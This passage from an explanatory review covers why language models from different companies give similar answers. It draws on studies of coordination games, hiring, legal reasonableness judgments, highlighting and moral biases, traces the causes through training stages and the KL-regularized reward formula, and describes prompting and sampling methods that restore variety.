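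Spreading out without a cue becomes much harder as the group grows. Yuan and colleagues prove that if N agents choose independently among K options with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

Uniform random choice reaches this limit. For two agents, the limit is (K − 1)/K, as before. For five agents and five tasks, it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or less than 4%. The same five agents could all match every time by always making the same choice.

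Repeated play gives agents a shared history that they could use to make different choices, but it doesn't always help. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran the minority game, in which 11 players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent did slightly better than the ten weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents it played against, though the difference could easily be chance. Six Pro agents did clearly worse than the five weaker agents they played against. This could happen even if they read their opponents correctly, because six players who follow the same rule are a majority on whichever side they choose.

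When all 11 agents were Pro, they won about 30% of the time. Players flipping coins would win about 38% of the time, and no group of 11 can average more than 45%. Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use as a coin flip. Most choices didn't follow the number, and groups of two or more Pro agents gained no clear advantage over the weaker agents. The study is a small pilot with one to three runs per setting, so the exact figures are unreliable.

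*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports a similar failure in a related game, where each player decides whether to go to a bar with limited room. Language models coordinated no better than people or simple baselines.

### The tradeoff between matching and spreading out

In the table of agreement rates, replacing two copies of one model with two different models lowers success at matching from 72% to 52% and raises success at differing from 73% to 92%. Ballestero and colleagues also found that pairs of models that agreed more when they had no incentive to match or differ tended to agree more both when trying to match and when trying to differ. How often a pair agrees without an incentive is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to whether it will do well at matching or at differing.

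Making the same choice helps agents that need to settle on a common meeting place or file format without talking. It hurts the two firms in the hiring example, where 73% of hires are highly productive if the agents read different sources and 69% if they read the same one. Agents that chose a source by flipping a coin would pick the same one half of the time and average 71%, while agents with the same default would always pick the same one and get 69%.

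A cue that distinguishes agents from one another can avoid the tradeoff. Yuan and colleagues instructed each copy to work out from the visible situation whether a target needed one agent or several, and then to do the part that matched its role. Across their tests of dividing and sharing targets, these copies succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for copies that had the same information but tried to predict each other. Being identical helped because copies tend to work out the same division of labor. But the method requires roles that all the agents know, and agents working for rival firms usually have nobody to assign those roles.

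## Judgments in hiring, law, reading and ethics

No one divides applicants among rival employers, so they favor the same people more often when their recruiters or models rate applicants similarly.

### Recruiters and simulated recruiters in Ecuador

*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025) reports an Inter-American Development Bank experiment with 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador, who were told they had been hired to test a hiring platform. Each recruiter filled ten vacancies, from janitorial assistant to software developer, by choosing between two applicants of similar age, education and experience. Many pairs differed in gender, Venezuelan origin or sexual orientation, which should be irrelevant to the choice.

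The researchers then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to create four teams of 277 simulated recruiters for the same vacancies:

- Robots received only the task.
- Avatars also received a persona based on one real recruiter's background and test results, and followed that recruiter's order of decisions.
- Clones received all of this but saw only the parts of the platform that their real recruiter had looked at.
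- Randomistas chose as if by tossing a coin.

A scale called machina measures how machine-like each recruiter's choices were. Recruiters score high if they often choose the applicant whom a reference AI, meant to represent the typical machine choice, would pick. Because recruiters saw different pairs, a simple count of matches could mislead. The researchers instead used item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who have answered different questions. In its two-parameter form,

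probability of matching the reference = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Here m is the recruiter's machina, b is the machina at which the probability of a match is 50%, and a sets how steeply that probability rises with m. The value of b was high for a technical manager's job. It was low for a warehouse assistant's job, so even recruiters with low machina tended to agree with the reference. In the table, the human average is 0 and the human standard deviation is 1.

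| | Average machina | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| Avatars | 1.53 | 0.72 |
| Clones | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomistas | −0.30 | 0.98 |

Personas alone did not widen the spread at all, although the paper's summary says impersonation brought it close to human levels. The spread reached the human level only when the researchers also restricted what each simulated recruiter could see, so some of the variety among real recruiters may come from looking at different parts of an application. The Clones' average was still well above the human one.

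The standard deviations measure diversity only roughly. All the Robots had the same instructions, but their scores still varied because each judged a different set of only ten pairs and because the model's choices are partly random. The experiment also used only one model, so it can't show whether another company's model would have preferred the same applicants.

### Whether human variety is just noise

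The coin tossers' scores resembled the human recruiters' more closely than any AI team's did. Abril and colleagues found that the mixture of Randomistas and Robots that best reproduced the human distribution had weights of 0.891 for the Randomistas and 0.109 for the Robots. The Randomistas' weight is larger because, as the table shows, the human average is 0.30 from theirs and 1.77 from the Robots', and the human spread is almost the same as the Randomistas'. The fit is only approximate, since a mixture with these weights would have a standard deviation of about 1.16.

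This suggests an objection to treating human diversity as valuable. If recruiters disagree because each of them is partly guessing, a uniform model that replaces them loses no insight. Coin tossers have no lasting preferences, so their scores differ only through luck over ten choices, and the human scores were no more spread out than that. The recruiters' backgrounds, personalities and test results together explained just 9% of the variation in their scores. Human judgment has other flaws too. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, report from a field experiment that human recruiters' assessments, unlike the AI's, suffered from several cognitive biases. (Biases that recruiters share are not noise, though, and would make their choices more alike.)

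But a recruiter can score close to the coin tossers without choosing at random. For example, a recruiter who always prefers the applicant with the shorter commute would match the reference about half the time if commutes have nothing to do with the model's choices. To distinguish a stable preference from random choice, researchers would need to show recruiters the same pair twice, but in this experiment each recruiter judged each vacancy once. In the General Social Survey retest, people repeated about 80% of their answers, so a good part of the disagreement on survey questions is stable.

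Even purely random variation makes decisions less likely to coincide. Suppose five employers each choose between the same two equally good applicants. If all five use a model that always prefers the first, the second gets no offers. If each employer tosses a coin instead, the second has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of getting no offers. Abril and colleagues use coin tossing as the fairness benchmark in their experiment because a fair rule should give equivalent applicants equal chances.

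Random variation in hiring decisions does more harm when one applicant is better than the other. Suppose the same two applicants apply to five employers. If all five use a model that picks the better applicant 90% of the time and makes the same choice for every employer, the better applicant is rejected by all five 10% of the time. If they instead use human recruiters who each independently pick the better applicant 60% of the time, this happens only about 1% of the time (0.4 to the fifth power), but each employer picks the weaker applicant 40% of the time instead of 10%.

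The objection therefore holds where one choice is clearly better and the model can recognize it, while the reply holds for near ties and where the same mistake by everyone would do more harm than scattered mistakes. Near ties may be common in hiring. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) finds that models struggle to choose the more qualified of two candidates with similar résumés, although most models' errors came from declining to choose.

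Disagreement that comes from different evidence is useful in a way that random disagreement isn't. In the example of the two firms, hires were better when one firm read CVs and the other read cover letters, and random errors would not have had that effect. An employer using a model can easily add randomness by drawing lots among close candidates, but this doesn't add a second perspective on them.

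### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Models from different companies sometimes rate applicants differently. In *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025), Claude, GPT and Gemini evaluated résumés for several kinds of employer, and their average scores differed significantly in four of eight comparisons. The models could still select the same applicants, since a model that scores everyone five points lower ranks them in the same order. The study also included three recruitment experts, too few to measure how much experts vary.

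The largest body of evidence from real hiring involves an older technology than language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers screened applicants through the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The study therefore shows how similarly one vendor's classifiers decide, but not whether language models from several companies would reject the same people.

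The researchers compared how often applicants failed to get a single recommendation with an independence baseline. This is the rate that would result if each position kept its own rejection rate r but its decisions had no connection with those of other positions:

chance of rejection everywhere = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

The average rejection rate was 41.8%. If every position had that rate, 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them, and less than 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The observed rates were 10% and 4%. The 4% is only about 21 of 522 applicants, but the observed rate was higher at every number of applications than the researchers' baseline, which uses the positions' actual rejection rates.

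Exceeding this baseline isn't necessarily a fault. Employers who look for the same qualities will reject some of the same people even if they share no algorithm. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

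For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere matched the rate expected if employers decided independently. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the earlier researchers designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which left little difference in quality for employers to agree on. Real applicants differ in quality, so their rejections might be correlated even at employers that share no vendor.

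The vendor's classifiers differed considerably. Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of them assess 939 of the applicants, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But applicants don't usually apply for every job. In simulated applications to a more realistic set of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the classifiers' decisions had been independent.

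The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues did use language models from several companies, but its rejection rate isn't directly comparable with these, because all of its firms were filling the same job.

### What counts as reasonable in law

The law often requires people to act reasonably without defining exactly what that means. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked for a number in 25 such situations, including how long a police traffic stop should last and how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. They put each question to 26 models from six companies, 20 times per model, and to 500 people recruited online. The models and about half of the people said what amount was legally reasonable, and the rest of the people said what amount was ideal.

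The table compares the models with the people who gave reasonable amounts. The typical deviation is the median distance of each answer from the median answer.

| | Median, people | Median, models | Typical deviation, people | Typical deviation, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
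| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Wait before a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, but not always in the same direction. Measured by typical deviation, which the researchers report for 22 questions, the models' answers varied less than people's on 13, equally on four and more on five.

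The figures for models pool repeated runs of different models, so they mix agreement between models with agreement among runs of the same model. Some of the agreement must be between models, however. For the traffic stop, the typical deviation was zero, which means that at least half of the answers were identical. Each model gave at most 20 of the about 500 answers, so at least 13 of the 26 models must have given the answer of 15 minutes.

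Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco conclude that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. When asked about a landlord's notice, for example, the models nearly always answered 24 hours. The models may have been recalling actual rules, while people were estimating. Some American states set 24 hours as the minimum notice, and federal immigration law sets a 90-day removal period. If so, part of the uniformity reflects shared knowledge of the law rather than a shared view of what is reasonable. The prompt also told the models to answer without reasoning, which would favor the first familiar number.

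Models' answers can vary widely without covering the range of human opinion. On what length of immigrant detention is reasonable, the models disagreed with one another far more than people did, but a randomly chosen model answer was longer than a randomly chosen human one about 94% of the time. A panel of these models would look diverse and still leave out most of the lengths people consider reasonable.

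On several questions, the models also favored governments and companies more than the human participants did. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants, though the differences between groups were small.

### Which sentences readers mark

In most comparisons, people and models respond to a researcher's instructions, and following the same instructions may make people more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) instead uses a human baseline of 2,523 sets of passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents, on a platform run by one of the researchers. Each of 18 models from 11 companies ranked all the sentences in a document by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

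Two selections can overlap just because both favor early or long sentences. The study therefore measures

excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected to be shared) / sentences chosen

The expected number comes from randomly replacing each selection with sentences of similar position and length. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model chose 14. Two readers shared 4.1 of these, 0.6 more than the expected number of about 3.5. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7, which is 2.8 more than the expected 5.9. Subtracting the expected overlap probably understates how alike the models are, because it removes overlap that comes from their shared preference for certain positions.

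GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are an unusually similar pair, with excess agreement of 0.203. The median was 0.093 over all 153 pairs of models, compared with 0.040 for two readers. Pairs from different companies had a median of 0.089, so similarity between models from the same company explains little of the result. Pairs of small models were about as alike as readers, at 0.041, while pairs of frontier models reached 0.164. Newer models also agreed more than older ones, but in this panel they were more often large and closed, so the effects of age and size are hard to separate.

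The method may understate how much readers agree. Readers don't rank their highlights, so when someone had marked too many sentences, the researchers kept a random selection, whereas the models kept their top choices. When the researchers used the readers' procedure on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the pair's excess agreement fell by 40%, to 0.122, which is still three times the readers' 0.040. If the typical pair of models lost the same proportion, its excess agreement would fall to about 0.056, only slightly above the readers' figure. The evidence for a large gap between models and readers therefore comes mainly from the leading models.

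The models were also all asked to rank by importance, while one reader may have been collecting quotations and another looking for a fact. To estimate how much this matters, Nakayashiki and Watanabe changed a model's instructions. Rewording them preserved 91% of the model's agreement with itself, but asking it to predict what a reader would mark preserved only 39%. Part of that drop may be because the model did the new task less well. Still, users who give their agents different goals would probably get more varied selections than this study found.

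Some of the variety among readers is probably noise, as with the recruiters. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a 1961 study in which people chose representative sentences from a text and made different choices when they repeated the task later. But the readers' highlights were not entirely random, since the combined choices of several readers predicted another reader's highlights better than a single reader's choices did. No model agreed with readers reliably more than readers agreed with one another.

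### Moral dilemmas and the status quo

GPT-3.5's unanimous judgment on the runaway trolley is an extreme case of low diversity on a moral question. Other work measures the direction of models' biases. *CogBias* (2026) defines omission bias as the tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than an equally harmful action. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models showed this bias more strongly than people did. Rewording a question so that "no" rather than "yes" meant acting also changed the models' advice but not people's answers.

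A stronger preference for one option can reduce diversity, but how much depends on how that preference is distributed across models and dilemmas. If 60% of people favor inaction in a two-option dilemma, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 90% of model answers favor it, two answers chosen at random agree 82% of the time. An average over many dilemmas can't show that model answers agree more often, because different models might favor inaction in different dilemmas.

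Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. It often coincides with omission bias because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published an experiment showing that people choose an option more often when it is presented as the status quo. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeats part of that experiment with 24 simulated respondents, who divided a budget between highways and car safety. All the models tested had a considerable status quo bias, though GPT-4o had less than the others.

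Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested the same tendency in a 2026 study of climate advice in *Environmental Research Communications*. Six chatbots advised on policies with a tradeoff, such as pausing wind turbines during bird migration, which would give up some of their emissions savings. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 scenarios, varied the size of the tradeoff from 1% to 100%, and presented each case once as a new policy and once as an existing one. The chatbots supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new.

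Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers. This is good evidence that the chatbots have a similar overall tendency, but it doesn't measure how often they agree, since they could support different policies equally often. The chatbots clearly share a shift in response to the same change in wording.

A general tendency to say "no" could produce some of this shift. In one version of the example that ScholarPeer describes, the user asks whether to introduce the pause, and in the other, the user asks whether to repeal it. A chatbot that answers "no" to both opposes the new policy and keeps the existing one, even if it has no preference for the status quo. The researchers used two phrasings of their scenarios, which may have reduced this problem.

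The bias also depended on the subject. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of it. Car sales provide a rough human baseline for the advice on cars. The chatbots recommended electric vehicles more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were buying them, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

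## Why models from different companies give similar answers, and what restores variety

Most companies disclose little about how they train their models, so the best evidence on why models agree comes from open projects that publish copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that shared data and text written by other models may explain the agreement it measured, but tests neither. Later researchers have compared the saved copies and retrained small models on altered data.

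### Overlapping text

Developers take much of their training text from the same public sources. If this overlap causes their models to give similar answers, then base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet been trained on example answers or ratings, should already favor the same answers.

Base models often don't answer questions, so Parikh compared probabilities instead of collecting answers. For each category in the one-word census, Parikh took about six of the panel's most common answers and checked which one each base model assigned the highest probability. Depending on the model, that answer was also the panel's most common one in 56% to 68% of the 96 categories, compared with 17% by chance. Much of the agreement on the most common answer therefore exists before post-training.

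Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models write metaphors by completing a sentence. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, 87% of the model's metaphors compared time to a river.

With this chatbot-like opening, base models from three developers most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, only OLMo and Qwen usually chose the same comparison, a thief (85% and 76%). Those two models therefore give the same answer about time at least 65% of the time, while Llama and OLMo can match at most 24% of the time. Llama and OLMo each repeat their own answers constantly, so a narrow range within each model doesn't guarantee agreement between models.

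These base models are recent, so the web pages they learned from probably include a good deal of chatbot output. The words "Sure! Happy to help." may simply lead a base model to imitate a chatbot. If so, the result partly reflects text that other models wrote. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen, which needed less prompting to converge.

In the census, the top answer was seldom the word in its category that is most frequent in ordinary text. This contradicts the simplest version of the overlapping-text explanation, that models give whichever word they have read most often. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models gave when asked to pick any word. Frequency has some influence, because more frequent words within a category tended to get more answers (an average correlation of 0.30). But a top answer's frequency was almost unrelated to how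 much it dominated its category (0.08).

Raw word frequency is a crude measure, though. "Potato" may be the more common word while "carrot" is the more common example of a vegetable, and a model could learn either fact just as easily. A better test would count how often each word appears as an example of its category. Until someone does this, the census rules out word frequency as the main cause, but overlapping training text remains a possible one.

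### Example answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to many kinds of request. Many developers then train it on pairs of answers ranked by quality, and finally use reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more probable. If the example answers cause models from different companies to agree, most of that agreement should already be present after supervised fine-tuning.

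Parikh gave the one-word prompts to copies of three open models saved at each stage. The table shows how often their answers matched the most common answer in the main panel of 105 models.

| | Base model | After example answers | After ranked pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

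Supervised fine-tuning was the largest step in all three. The variety of OLMo 3.1 32B's own answers fell at the same stage, from the equivalent of about nine equally common answers per category to about two and a half. It fell only slightly further after that.

Part of this step is just learning to answer at all, but comparing probabilities avoids that problem. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the examples mostly strengthened an existing favorite. The panel's favorite answer ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after the examples, but its share of the probability among the top answers rose from 44% to 58%.

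Fortier and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer replies. They gave four open models the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. After supervised fine-tuning, replies to most requests had an average similarity above 0.7, and later training stages raised this only modestly. The level means little, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies expressing different ideas also score about 0.7 with the same embedding program. The small later increases are more informative, but the study has no comparable figures for base models, so it can't show how much supervised fine-tuning changed similarity.

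To see what examples can do, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. This was enough to produce a clear favorite for four of the five topics they tested, even though none of those favorites appeared in the examples. They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each topic:

- When the extra metaphor used the model's existing favorite comparison, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of answers afterward.
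- When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1% to 12%.
- When it compared the topic to food, as in "time is a sandwich", the model did not pick it up for any topic, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used the river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that example answers can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their data support a weaker claim, that introducing a new default takes more repetition than strengthening an old one, because the model did learn an implausible metaphor for time after seeing it five to seven times. Commercial training sets also contain far more examples than the one used in this study.

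This mechanism can make models from different companies agree even if the companies don't share example answers. If their base models all slightly favor the same answer, training on almost any set of examples could strengthen that preference in each model.

### Ratings and the reward formula

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers even when its reward is accurate. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, explain why. ("Mode collapse" is the usual name for a model's concentration on one or a few of many good answers.)

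Developers usually give the training two goals, to earn a high reward and to stay close to the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability of answer y in the starting model, π(y) for its probability in the trained one and R(y) for its reward. The training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second line defines the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes the model for differing from the starting model.

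At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires R(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

best π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model answers the charity's question with "save" 60% of the time and "repair the roof" 40% of the time. Raters slightly prefer "save", so it earns an extra reward of 0.1. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the weight of "save" by exp(0.1/0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.39. The weights become 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 and 0.4, so the trained model gives "save" about 92% of the time and "repair the roof" about 8%.

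The 92/8 split is the best compromise between the two goals, with a total of 0.079. Keeping the model at 60/40 gives 0.060. Always saying "save" gives 0.074, which is lower than 0.079 because the penalty for moving away from the starting model is larger.

The reward enters through an exponential, so the split is very sensitive to β. With β = 0.5, the same bonus gives only 65/35, while with β = 0.01 the model answers "repair" about three times in 100,000. If both answers earn the same reward, the split stays at 60/40 for any β, so training doesn't raise the share of an equally good answer that started out rare.

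*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer with some probability in the starting model keeps some probability after training. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion, since both results follow from the same formula. But an answer with a probability of three in 100,000 is too rare to help someone who wants varied advice.

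### Why a narrow model need not match another company's

The formula describes one model. Whether two companies' models come to agree depends on whether their starting models or rewards are alike. The next table compares the example model with a second company's model, using the same bonus and β.

| Second model's starting split (save/repair) | Answer that earns its bonus | Agreement before | Agreement after |
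|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Save | 52% | 85% |
| 40/60 | Save | 48% | 78% |
| 60/40 | Repair | 52% | 22% |
| 40/60 | Repair | 48% | 15% |

With a bonus this large, models trained on similar rewards agree closely even if they favored different answers at the start. Opposite rewards make the two models less alike than they were before training, though each now gives a narrower range of answers.

There is a good reason to expect similar rewards, since different companies' raters may share the same tastes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this "typicality bias" enters the ratings. They tested it on 6,874 pairs of replies from an existing collection, where raters had scored both replies to a request as equally correct. Raters tended to judge the more predictable reply more helpful. The study represents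 the reward as

reward = true quality + α × ln π₀(y)

and estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models measures predictability. A positive α means that typical replies get a bonus. Equal correctness doesn't guarantee equal quality, however, and predictable text may also be clearer, so some of this bonus may be deserved.

Substituting this reward into the formula raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, before accounting for true quality. With illustrative values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the power is 3, and a 60/40 split between two equally good answers becomes 77/23. Agreement between two models that both start at 60/40 rises from 52% to 65%. If one starts at 60/40 and the other at 40/60, agreement falls from 48% to 35%, because each one's reward favors its own starting preference. Under this account of the bias, ratings make companies' models agree more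 only where their base models already lean the same way. If raters instead judge typicality by what is common in their culture, the bonus would be the same for every company and could overcome different starting points, as in the second row of the table.

Automated raters can also reduce variety. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that the reward models used in training give different scores to replies that people consider equally good, and the exponential weighting of scores in training can turn these meaningless differences into a strong preference. However, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges other text. This gives some reason to doubt that the bias must grow when each new model is used to rate the next.

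### Which stage matters most

Several studies attribute the loss of variety to preference training, which is training on ratings or rankings. Parikh cites Mingyi Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which attributes a model's tendency to repeat itself mainly to this stage. Parikh also cites an earlier study by Robert Kirk and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at handling unfamiliar requests but reduced the diversity of their output. In the census's open models, by contrast, all the training after the example answers changed the results only a little, and in Tülu the later stages slightly reduced agreement with the panel.

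The findings may be compatible because they rest on different measures. Liu's finding concerns how much one model repeats itself, while the census mainly measures how close a model's answers are to other models' answers. One-word answers may also be a special case. Parikh cites work by Chenghao Yang and colleagues in which post-training concentrated probability most at the start of a reply, and a one-word answer consists only of that start. Mixed results are also to be expected because, under the reward formula, the effect of preference training depends on the rewards and on β, which vary between developers.

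Two DeepSeek models show how much later training can affect the variety of a model's answers. According to the company's documentation, V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model. V3-0324 gave the same answer in all eight runs in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories. DeepSeek's later training must account for the difference, although it included further training on text as well as a new form of reinforcement learning. Models with the same pretraining can therefore differ in how consistently they give their most common answers, even if pretraining may influence what those answers are.

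### Training on other models' outputs

Developers increasingly train models on text written by existing models. If this is why models from different companies give similar answers, those models should share specific habits that are rare in human writing, and the habits should appear at the stage of training when the model-written text is introduced.

"Serendipity" fits this description well. Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times at each stage of training. The base model never produced "serendipity", but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after training on ranked pairs and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million example answers. Some of those examples show a model using software tools, including an invented tool that returns a random word. This tool returns "serendipity"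 most often (21 times).

This is the most concrete evidence so far of how one model's habit could pass to another, but it is only a correlation. Two smaller open models never gave the word at any stage, in 50 attempts each. Parikh proposes testing the idea directly by training the same base model with and without the examples that contain the word.

DeepSeek's models are again mixed evidence. V3-0324, whose training included answers written by the company's reasoning model R1, was highly repetitive. The development of V3.2 also involved model-written reasoning, but that model was among the least conventional in the census. Training on other models' text therefore doesn't always make a model's answers uniform, and the rest of the training seems to matter at least as much.

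### Convergence with capability

Stronger models may agree more simply because they are stronger. On factual questions, better models find the same correct answer, but it's less clear why they should also agree when naming a tree or writing a metaphor. A more accurate predictor of human text should reproduce the human spread of answers. Two perfect predictors of the students' first answers would each produce "oak" 31% of the time, not 95%. Better prediction alone could make models' probabilities more alike, but some other step has to turn a popular answer into a nearly universal one.

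Several results link capability with agreement. Large, recent models agreed more than small ones about which sentences in a document were important, and models were more repetitive in languages they translated well. Parikh also cites *NoveltyBench*, a 2025 benchmark in which larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. In the census, the leading American companies' models averaged 1.54 bits of surprisal, compared with 2.33 for small open models, whose answers were thus a good deal less conventional.

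But large models also tend to be newer and to have had more post-training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability. The pattern also has exceptions within single companies. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 bits, while Claude Sonnet 5, from the same generation, scored only 1.19. The Llama model that settled on the river is small by current standards, so models can converge without being highly capable.

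### Rewording the request

Interventions are another way to test the causes. The reward formula predicts that training makes unusual answers rare but does not remove them, so a different request might bring them back.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings, across 12 topics and 15 models. One rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach. All five raised the diversity of the replies on most measures, and differences in length did not explain the gains.

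The poet instruction mainly made each model less repetitive and did less to make different models unlike each other. Effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of embeddings varies, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average for replies from one model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all models' replies together. For the differences between the models' average replies, it rose only from 6.5 to 8.1, and average dissimilarity between models, a simpler measure, did not increase.

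Rewording had a smaller effect on ideas than on embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that a labeling model could classify. But the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the two figures for the most common idea aren't fully comparable. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure the quality of the metaphors.

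This result bears on a disagreement about how to restore variety. *Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p, a sampling method that is supposed to increase variety, and found that replies remained similar. It concluded that better training should be part of the solution, so that users don't have to choose special settings. Schaeffer and colleagues object that human ratings collected by min-p's own inventors show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods that don't require retraining. They add that a company could reword requests internally, without any effort from users.

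Rewording a prompt changes the single answer a system gives, so it can affect decisions as well as lists of options. But telling a system to be surprising suits poetry better than advice. A charity with a leaking roof would not benefit from an adviser that rules out repairs because most advisers would suggest them. Systems from different companies could also all switch to the same second choice, as they did with durian.

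### Several answers at once

Negatively correlated sampling means asking one model for several replies that differ from each other, so that including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' study of everyday prompts, this made a set of four replies about four times as likely to include a traditional one.

The same researchers used this method to test whether uniform replies prevent models from learning people's preferences. If a rater who values religious faith sees four secular replies, the rater's choice can't reveal that preference, so a model trained on such choices can't learn it. Using prompts from an existing collection, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate replies: independent replies from one Llama model, independent replies from 21 different models, and differing replies that the Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o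 then played the rater, always choosing the reply closer to a given value, such as tradition.

Training Llama models on these choices hardly moved them toward the chosen value when the candidate replies were independent, even when 21 models had written them. The trained model's replies beat the original's only about half the time, as they would by chance. When the candidates were the differing replies from a single model, the trained model's replies won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the percentages depend on how it interpreted each value, but this applies equally to all three sets. How the researchers asked for replies mattered far more for collecting preferences than how many models wrote them.

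This supports and extends the explanation based on ratings. Even raters with varied tastes can't pass them on to a model if the replies they compare are all alike. However, the experiment used a separately trained model for each value, so it shows how to build models that differ from one another, not how to build one model whose default answers vary.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes the related technique of asking a model for several answers together with their probabilities. For example, a user might request five jokes about coffee and an estimate of how likely each one is. The researchers collected 30 answers per prompt from several models and scored diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers, multiplied by 100.

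| | One answer per request | Lists of five | Lists of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

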